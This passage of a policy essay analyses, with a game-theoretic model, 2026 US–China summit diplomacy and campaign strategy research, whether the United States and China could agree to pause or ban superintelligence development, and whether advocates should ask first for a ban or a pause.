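C ≥ s × W × (e^B − 1) × p ÷ (1 − s) − 1

The second threshold is higher in the cases below, because a country that pauses alone will probably lose and is still exposed to the risk its rival takes.

As a worked example, suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), and the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. A catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 4). A country with these values would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of a safe victory and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The expected payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

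| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.00, 0.16 |
| **Leader races** | 0.23, −0.48 | 0.02, −0.37 |

If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.27 by pausing and 0.16 by racing, so it pauses. If the leader races, the follower loses less by racing too. The leader's choices follow the same pattern. It is therefore stable for both countries to pause or for both to race, though both would much rather pause together. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

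They name three other situations. In Preemption, both countries race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing assurances. Applying their formulas to three sizes of lead gives these ranges for C:

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
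| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If the two countries were equally advanced in AI, they could negotiate a pause even if both were only moderately worried, but they would have to trust each other. If one had a large lead, trust would matter less, because the leader would be safe enough to pause regardless of what the follower did. The main difficulty would then be persuading the follower to pause, since it would have little chance of winning unless it took risks.

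Two changes make a pause easier. If losing the race is less terrible (W = 0.7), the follower with a 27 percent chance will join a pause once C reaches 1.7, instead of 2.8. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold between equals from 1.6 to 0.8, because racing then gives a smaller advantage.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk. If the risk is 5 percent, the follower in the worked example won't join a pause until C reaches 4.8. If it is 50 percent, a C of 0.5 is enough. Two governments could therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about pausing, because one thought it unlikely.

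The model includes no inspectors and no punishment for cheating. Roussel and colleagues say that a pause could serve both countries' interests and still be impractical if neither could verify it. Inspections could also make a pause possible where the model predicts a race. Suppose C is 2 in the worked example. The follower gets 0.34 by racing while the leader pauses and 0.27 by pausing, so it races, and the leader races in response. Both end up worse off than if both had paused. If inspectors caught every violation, a penalty of slightly more than 0.07 would make pausing the better choice for the follower. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be about 0.15.

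Both countries in the model put the same cost, C, on losing control. If their estimates differ, the follower's matters more. In the worked example, a pause can hold if the leader puts C at 1 and the follower puts it at 4, but both race if the leader puts it at 4 and the follower at 1. If America is ahead, an American government that wanted a pause might therefore accomplish more by convincing China of the danger than by becoming more worried itself.

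Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two countries by arguing that few places have enough computing power and talent to build superintelligence. They expect a pause would be harder to sustain with more countries. If American and Chinese leaders both thought a third country might build superintelligence first, each would have less to gain by stopping, even if they trusted each other completely.

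The paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. It includes the open letter of March 2023 and a statement that May in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In polls that year, 43 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause humanity's extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023. The next month, 28 countries meeting in Britain signed a declaration on AI risks, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes.

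This shows that more people took AI risks seriously, but the model depends on what Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, believe. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Governments can also open safety institutes to manage an industry they intend to expand, so the institutes are weak evidence that any government puts C above the threshold. Roussel and colleagues also have an interest in the question, since two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 Statement. Anyone can check their algebra, but their choice of evidence on changing perceptions favors their case.

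### Would the leader and the follower want the same limit?

The halt in this model is a temporary pause by both countries, after which one of them builds superintelligence safely and wins. Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for the halt that the 2025 Statement proposed, but their model doesn't cover a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence.

A permanent ban can be added to the model by giving each country a value *v*, between 0 for losing and 1 for winning, for the outcome where nobody ever builds superintelligence. In the worked example, a country's expected payoff from a shared pause equals its chance of winning afterward. Each country therefore prefers a permanent ban to a pause only if its *v* is above that chance, which is 0.73 for the leader and 0.27 for the follower.

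| If *v* is 0.5 and C is 4 | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.02 | −0.37 |
| Both pause, then one wins safely | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Permanent ban | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both countries prefer either limit to a race, but they disagree about which limit to adopt. This is Fearon's bargaining problem, and it could keep them racing for years while each holds out for the limit it prefers.

Several changes could reverse these preferences:

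- **The follower catches up during the pause.** Once the two are level, the leader gets 0.5 from either limit. If it expects to fall behind, it should prefer the ban.
- **The pause doesn't make superintelligence safe.** If a 5 percent risk remains after the pause, the leader's payoff from pausing drops to 0.49 and the follower's to 0.06. Both should then prefer the ban, though the leader only barely.
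- **A ban preserves the leader's other advantages.** The United States would keep its strengths in chips and ordinary AI if nobody built superintelligence. If China therefore valued such a world at only 0.2, it would prefer a pause.
- **Both countries expect to win.** If the leader puts its chances at 73 percent and the follower puts its own at 60, both prefer a pause to a ban they value at 0.5.

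A pause helps the country that is behind catch up only if it can keep making progress during the pause. If the United States stopped alone, China could keep training. If both stopped, Chinese companies could still study published American research, steal model weights or wait for better Chinese chips. But American companies can buy better chips and could stockpile them for the restart. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, a short pause with no limit on chips might widen the American lead.

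A follower that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, according to Tingley, a political scientist who studies bargaining when power shifts. Its rival may therefore prefer a damaging conflict now, and the more the rival cares about the future, the stronger the temptation. If China's chip industry were improving quickly, an American president might refuse a five-year pause for this reason but accept a six-month one. A permanent ban would remove the race to build superintelligence, but American leaders would still have to worry about what a stronger China might do when it no longer wanted the ban.

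The model also lets countries choose only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that if countries could reconsider over time, each would pause until further safety work was worth less than the advantage of moving first. That would favor a temporary pause over a permanent ban, with the length of the pause depending on how quickly safety research progressed. If researchers found that superintelligence could never be made safe, the same reasoning would support a permanent pause.

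Neither government has published its estimate of who would win. Bessent says American labs must keep their lead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Both sides have reasons to sound confident in public, so these statements are only weak evidence that each expects to win. If both do, a permanent ban would be harder for either government to accept than a temporary pause.

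### What the two governments have said

The Trump administration had opposed global control of AI for at least a year before Trump repeated the objection in his 2026 speech to the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized global governance of AI. Trump added in his speech that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also said the Justice Department would watch AI closely.

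Trump also mocked the danger that a ban is meant to prevent. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who warned about global warming. If he believes this, he thinks that losing control is very unlikely or would do very little harm, and the model predicts that he will race.

China supports more international governance, and its officials speak more openly about losing control of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and China's national AI safety framework, updated that September, lists loss of control as a risk. But the Chinese government has not called for a halt. It wants AI throughout its economy, and the organization it proposed would promote development as well as safety.

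Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After their May meeting in Beijing, *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed AI among the hardest questions the leaders had left outside their new trade board. In July, officials planned the first US–China dialogue on AI during Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

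The Washington summit in September produced two agreements on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither requires a company to stop anything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

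The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, including products already on sale. The name therefore makes the talks sound closer to a discussion of a ban than they are. When Trump's officials speak of cooperation on super intelligence, they don't mean an agreement about systems that greatly exceed the best humans.

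*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant even to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow development.

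At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement, so China may describe the commitment more loosely. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI on the same day.

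| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety talks and incident alerts | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control | Agreed for major military operations, according to Bessent | Xi wants it for all AI |
| International rules for AI | Trump rejects them | Proposed a world organization in 2025 |
| Slower development | Trump refuses | Xi rebuffed calls for it |
| A pause or ban on superintelligence | No known proposal | No known proposal |

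The human-control commitment, like the 22-country declaration in September, has no stated end date and requires few concessions from the governments, because generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Economic bargains that require larger concessions have been shorter. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments extended a trade truce only until 10 January 2027. This fits the idea that rivals find short agreements easier when a lot of money is at stake, though tariffs are much easier to restore than a lead in AI.

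Chinese scholars are more hopeful about cooperation than American conservatives are. In its assessment of the May summit, Fudan University's center on AI governance (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and thought the meeting had made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. These judgments are compatible because rivals can cooperate to prevent accidents while competing in other areas.

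Some Chinese scientists want firmer limits than their government has proposed. In Shanghai in July 2025, Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in calling for international red lines for AI systems, with compliance that inspectors could verify. These red lines could be permanent, but they would forbid particular behavior without stopping frontier training.

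### Would leaders who understood the danger sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the race to build superintelligence would end if governments understood the consequences. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the leaders of the country that built it. A leader who believed this would see nothing to gain from building it, and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die.

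They admit that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone would die. Their case therefore depends on convincing leaders that the odds are far worse. That belief would also make a permanent ban easier to accept, since nobody would mind giving up a technology forever if it could only kill them.

In the model, fear alone might not be enough to bring about a pause. Suppose both countries in the worked example believe that racing carries a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. Each would gladly pause if the other did. But if one country is racing anyway, the other hardly reduces the danger by stopping, and gains slightly by trying for the 5 percent chance of a safe victory. A race therefore remains a stable outcome, though a terrible one for both. Frightened leaders would still need some way to reassure or stop each other.

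Yudkowsky and Soares propose enforcing a treaty through monitoring and, as in their institute's draft treaty, military force as a last resort. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. An alliance of major powers might deter a small country this way. It's much harder to see how the United States could bomb Chinese data centers, or China bomb American ones, without risking the kind of disaster the treaty was supposed to prevent.

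Skeptics doubt that either country would trust the other, however long the limit lasted. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a strong objection to a unilateral ban. It applies less to a treaty that binds both countries, although Alibaba's investment gives Americans a reason to doubt that China would comply.

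The summits of 2026 give skeptics more evidence. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" because of their use in cyberattacks. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. His assurance could therefore cover a short pause but not a permanent ban, which would have to bind his successors.

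Distrust could nevertheless do more harm to a short pause than to a permanent ban. Inspectors would need months to find and visit the relevant data centers, so a six-month pause might be nearly over before either country knew whether the other had complied. Under a permanent ban, the countries could start with the largest sites and add checks as they learned where cheating was most likely. They would also have more reason to pay for an inspection system they expected to use for decades. Until that system was working, though, each country would have to trust the other, with no date on which it could legally resume development.

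## Should advocates ask first for a ban, a pause or both?

The order in which advocates ask for a ban and a pause matters little unless the first campaign changes the second's chance of success. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one or granting a smaller one, but they mostly tested favors much smaller than passing a law. Asking for a ban and a pause together helps campaigners with different aims cooperate, but it can also unite their opponents in a legislature.

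### What four campaigns want

PauseAI, an international campaign group, calls its demand a pause, but it is a very broad conditional ban. PauseAI (2024) wants nobody to train systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. If the safety problem proves unsolvable, the pause would never end. A government that adopted this limit now would stop companies from training systems comparable to those they already sell. PauseAI thinks individual countries, especially the United States, should start at once. But it doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while others continue, so it also wants a treaty signed by every UN member and an international agency to approve large training runs.

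ControlAI asks for a prohibition because it thinks partial measures leave the hardest step to somebody else. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* gives the example of safety testing, which may reveal that a model is dangerous but doesn't oblige the company to stop. ControlAI also accuses many people who feared extinction of playing down that fear in public for over a decade. By that standard, a campaigner who wants a ban should not ask for a pause just because it sounds more reasonable.

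ControlAI has moved in stages. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out national laws followed by a treaty, and describes a trial campaign in which more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed, acknowledged the risk of extinction and endorsed binding regulation in under three months. The bill for a ban came well over a year later. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares this recruitment with eight other British campaigns and recommends further funding, but recruitment doesn't show how many signatories would vote for a ban.

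The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers. The campaign's pledge in *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Governments would track AI chips, and the United States, China and other major countries would agree on a speed limit that inspectors could check. The campaign says a slowdown is its only demand, but it also endorses the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement.

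| Campaign | How long | What it would limit | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | No end date in its British draft bill | Superintelligence and steps toward it, such as automated AI research | National laws, then a treaty |
| PauseAI | Until systems are safe and under democratic control | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | National action now, then a treaty |
| Future of Life Institute | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Superintelligence | Government prohibition |
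| Team Human | Not stated | The pace of frontier AI | Agreement among major powers |

### Objections to each demand

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the conditional ban in a debate with Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The debate is reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would probably catch useful systems. As an example, he described an AI that outperforms every lawyer and programmer and does decades of science in a few years without threatening anyone. He thought that in practice legislators would outlaw the model two generations ahead of the current one.

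Ball also pointed out that somebody has to build large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. If the law allowed only an approved group to do so, that group would have a dangerous monopoly. He doubted that other countries would cooperate in any case.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. A regulator would set safety standards, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and companies would have to convince independent experts that their systems met them. Ball observed that this was a licensing system, not a ban. Some legislators who would reject a ban might accept licensing, but people who signed the Statement to get a ban might feel misled. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, signed it and still dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, though he says he might "hold my nose and go for it".

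Ball also objected to licensing. He expected industries and workers threatened by AI to use a powerful regulator against it, for example by getting the regulator to reject models that would eliminate jobs. He preferred to let courts deal with harms while standards developed over a decade or more. Tegmark thought that approach had worked for cars but would fail for a technology with which society must not make even one mistake.

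Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with disasters that would cost more than any company owns. He had also come to support a California law on catastrophic risks after OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that AI's growing skill at reasoning could make biological weapons easier to develop. Because a specific danger persuaded him to support that law, advocates may have more success with skeptics like him if they tie each request to something AI can already do.

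Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, is much more sympathetic to restraint. He wants governments to be able to stop AI development if evidence shows they must, which he calls "building the brakes". He doubts the value of plans that only forbid things, because a halt lasting decades would be hard to sustain as leaders changed and more countries became able to build dangerous AI. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that has no serious way to approve safe systems. This second objection applies more to ControlAI's draft bill than to PauseAI's proposal, which includes an agency to approve training runs.

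Carlsmith also dislikes the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve the safety problem before the race resumes. He would prefer rules that apply at every new level of capability and can realistically be met. He warns against demanding near-certainty before lifting a limit, since people face other dangers while they wait. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, the minimum reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year's delay is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would easily pass that test but is less sure about decades.

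Other campaigners have criticized the pause and the slowdown. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the Existential Risk Observatory's 2024 plan, reports that many people don't consider PauseAI's global pause politically palatable, because dangerous AI might still be far off and current AI can do a lot of good. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. After world leaders called for pacing in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted practical measures to follow.

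Team Human's demand is vague enough to attract people with different concerns. One creator signed to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation. It's unclear what law would satisfy both, so legislators could respond to the campaign with almost any measure that slowed AI a little.

### Large request first or small request first?

A campaign could demand a ban, expect to lose and then offer a pause as a compromise. The best-known evidence for this approach is *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975). In that study, assistants asked some students in Arizona only to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17 percent agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer at a detention center every week for two years. All of those students refused, and 50 percent then agreed to the zoo trip. Among students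 who only heard about the larger favor, 25 percent agreed to the trip.

Cialdini and colleagues explained the result as reciprocity, in which people who see someone make a concession feel they should make one too. The result is one of the more reliable findings in social psychology. A team in Germany repeated the experiment 45 years later with 410 people, and SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, written by one of the researchers, reports almost the same pattern.

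A campaign could instead start with a small request. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in California and asked if a team of men could spend two hours cataloging the products in their homes. Only 22 percent agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53 percent of women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In a second experiment, 76 percent of residents who had already accepted a tiny road-safety sign agreed to put a large, ugly one on their front lawns, while 17 percent of those with no earlier request did.

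No one has since found effects that large, according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In the paper's own repetition of the experiment in 2003, starting with a small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

The experiments differ from lawmaking in ways that matter for the choice between a ban and a pause:

- **Who asks.** In another experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 55 percent of students agreed to the smaller favor when one person made both requests. When a second person made the smaller request, only 11 percent did. If ControlAI demands a ban and PauseAI then asks for less, legislators may not see any concession to repay.
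- **When they ask.** Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) found that starting with a large request worked if the smaller one followed at once, but not if it came seven to ten days later. Starting with a small request worked either way. A defeated bill may not return for months or years.
- **What counts as success.** Medical Xpress (2012) reports on research which found that people who had first refused a large request often promised money but were much less likely to hand it over. A government that signed a treaty in the same spirit might not enforce it.

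Legislators would also probably recognize both techniques, whereas the students had only a moment to answer a stranger.

International agreements offer some support for starting small. The Montreal Protocol, which saved the ozone layer and which Team Human cites as a ban on harmful chemicals, originally required countries only to halve their use of the main ones. That was in 1987, and its members agreed on a complete phase-out three years later. By then they had growing scientific evidence, and manufacturers were developing substitutes, so the modest start doesn't explain the ban by itself. Companies that gave up superintelligence would have no obvious substitute to sell.

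### Do radical campaigns help moderate ones?

Even if legislators never consider a ban, a loud campaign for one might make a pause look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

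Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the first group's aims were radical or moderate, and whether its tactics were. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either within a year or over 15 years. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

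| Support for the moderate climate group, out of 100 | First group has moderate aims | First group has radical aims |
|---|---|---|
| First group uses moderate tactics | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| First group uses radical tactics | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by nearly 4 points, a small effect, but radical aims made no detectable difference. A ban and a pause differ in aims, so this is evidence against demanding a ban just to make a pause look reasonable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the margin of error allows an effect of about 3 points.

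Radical aims reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals. This drop was eight times the 0.24 points that the moderate group gained from the other group's radical tactics.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design encouraged participants to contrast the groups, because they read about one right after the other. Outside a survey, people might hear about a radical group for months and come to dislike the whole movement. Opponents could also deliberately link the two groups.

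In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) followed German climate groups over several years to find out whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments.

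In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, news articles and comments on left-leaning news sites became more favorable to Fridays for Future, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favorable. None of the gains appeared over longer periods. If American opinion followed the same pattern, disruptive protests against AI might briefly raise support for a pause among Democrats while making it harder to win Republican votes. However, commenters are unusually opinionated, and the study could not control what else was in the news.

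### A comparison in expected years

To choose between a ban and a pause, advocates would need to estimate each one's chance of adoption and how long it would last, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a permanent ban has a 5 percent chance of adoption and, once adopted, a 10 percent yearly risk of collapse. It would last ten years on average, so asking for it yields 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 expected years of restraint. Suppose a two-year pause has a 20 percent chance of adoption and the same yearly risk. It would last 1.81 years on average, because it might collapse early, so asking for it yields 0.2 × 1.81 = 0.36 expected years.

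The ban is ahead, but the pause might lead to a ban. The pause has an 82 percent chance of reaching its end. Let *q* be the chance that a ban then follows, with the same average life of ten years. The pause now yields

0.36 + 0.2 × 0.82 × *q* × 10 = 0.36 + 1.64*q*

and it overtakes the ban once *q* exceeds about 8 percent. Past pauses are too few and too varied to show whether the true figure is above or below that.

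The general formula for the break-even value is simple:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*) × e^(*hT*)

Here *r* is the ban's chance of adoption divided by the pause's, *h* is the yearly risk of collapse and *T* is the length of the pause in years. If public alarm doubled both chances of adoption, the choice between a ban and a pause would not change. If it doubled only the ban's, the pause would need a much better chance of leading to a ban to be worth asking for first.

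| Change to the example | Ban's expected years | Pause's expected years, if no ban follows | *q* at which the pause overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.36 | 8% |
| Ban's chance of adoption is 10% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Ban's chance of adoption is 2% | 0.20 | 0.36 | Already ahead |
| Yearly risk of collapse is 5% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 17% |
| Yearly risk of collapse is 20% | 0.25 | 0.33 | Already ahead |
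| Pause lasts six months | 0.50 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Pause lasts five years | 0.50 | 0.79 | Already ahead |

The choice depends most on how likely a pause is to pass relative to a ban. Nobody has measured this, so advocates who agree about everything else could still disagree about strategy. They should usually ask for the ban if they think a pause is twice as likely to pass, but for the pause if they think it is ten times as likely.

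The calculation also treats every year of restraint as equally useful. If nobody can build a superintelligence for another three years, the useful restraint from a ban that covers only superintelligence falls to 0.37 expected years. A pause on frontier training, which slows companies from its first day, would then provide about as much useful restraint as the ban, even if the pause never led to a ban.

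Advocates who fail with one request can also try the other. In the break-even case, each request is worth 0.5 expected years. Asking for the ban first, then for the pause if the ban fails, yields 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.98 expected years. The opposite order yields 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90. This small advantage for asking for the ban first reverses if a failed ban campaign lowers the pause's chance from 20 percent to below about 17. A defeat could easily lower the chance that much by making restraint look extreme, or raise it by making legislators think seriously about superintelligence for the first time.

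### Asking for both at once

Sanders avoided choosing an order by demanding both. In a post quoted by Axios, he called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". Team Human cites a September 2026 survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 68 percent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A year earlier, Verasight had found 67 percent in favor of a temporary pause by itself. The wording and dates differ, so adding a ban could still reduce support, but a large loss looks unlikely.

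Combining a ban and a pause in one bill could gain or lose votes in a legislature. Suppose that, of 100 legislators, 45 would vote for a bill containing only the ban and 40 for one containing only the pause, with 30 willing to vote for either. If legislators care more about blocking the part they dislike than passing the part they want, the combined bill gets 30 votes, fewer than either separate bill. If they care more about passing the part they want, it gets 55, enough in a chamber that needs a simple majority.

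Most signs so far suggest that combining a ban with a pause unites opponents of each. Casar had to answer critics of the domestic pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) later objected to the ban, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. Someone who shares only one of these objections still has a reason to oppose the whole bill. Chipmakers with the most to fear from a pause and AI developers with the most to fear from a ban would also have reason to oppose the same bill.

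Combining a pause and a ban in one bill also makes each less attractive. The pause imposes an immediate burden that a ban on superintelligence alone would avoid, and the ban removes the prospect of building superintelligence later, which makes a pause acceptable to whoever leads the race. The combination is therefore a poor compromise between a leading country that wants a pause and a trailing one that wants a ban.

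Asking for both a ban and a pause gives sponsors something to concede. They could offer to drop the pause during negotiations. This would be closer to Cialdini's successful experiments than separate campaigns are, because the same people would make both requests with little delay. Legislators would have to believe the sponsors really wanted what they gave up. Sponsors could drop the ban instead, but they might lose supporters who regard superintelligence as absolutely wrong.

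Campaigners can cooperate without putting the ban and the pause in one bill. ControlAI and PauseAI could share volunteers and publicity while friendly legislators introduced the two measures separately, each with its own cosponsors. A legislator who disliked one could then vote for the other. But Congress might pass only the ban, which Sanders and Casar seem to have thought too weak by itself.
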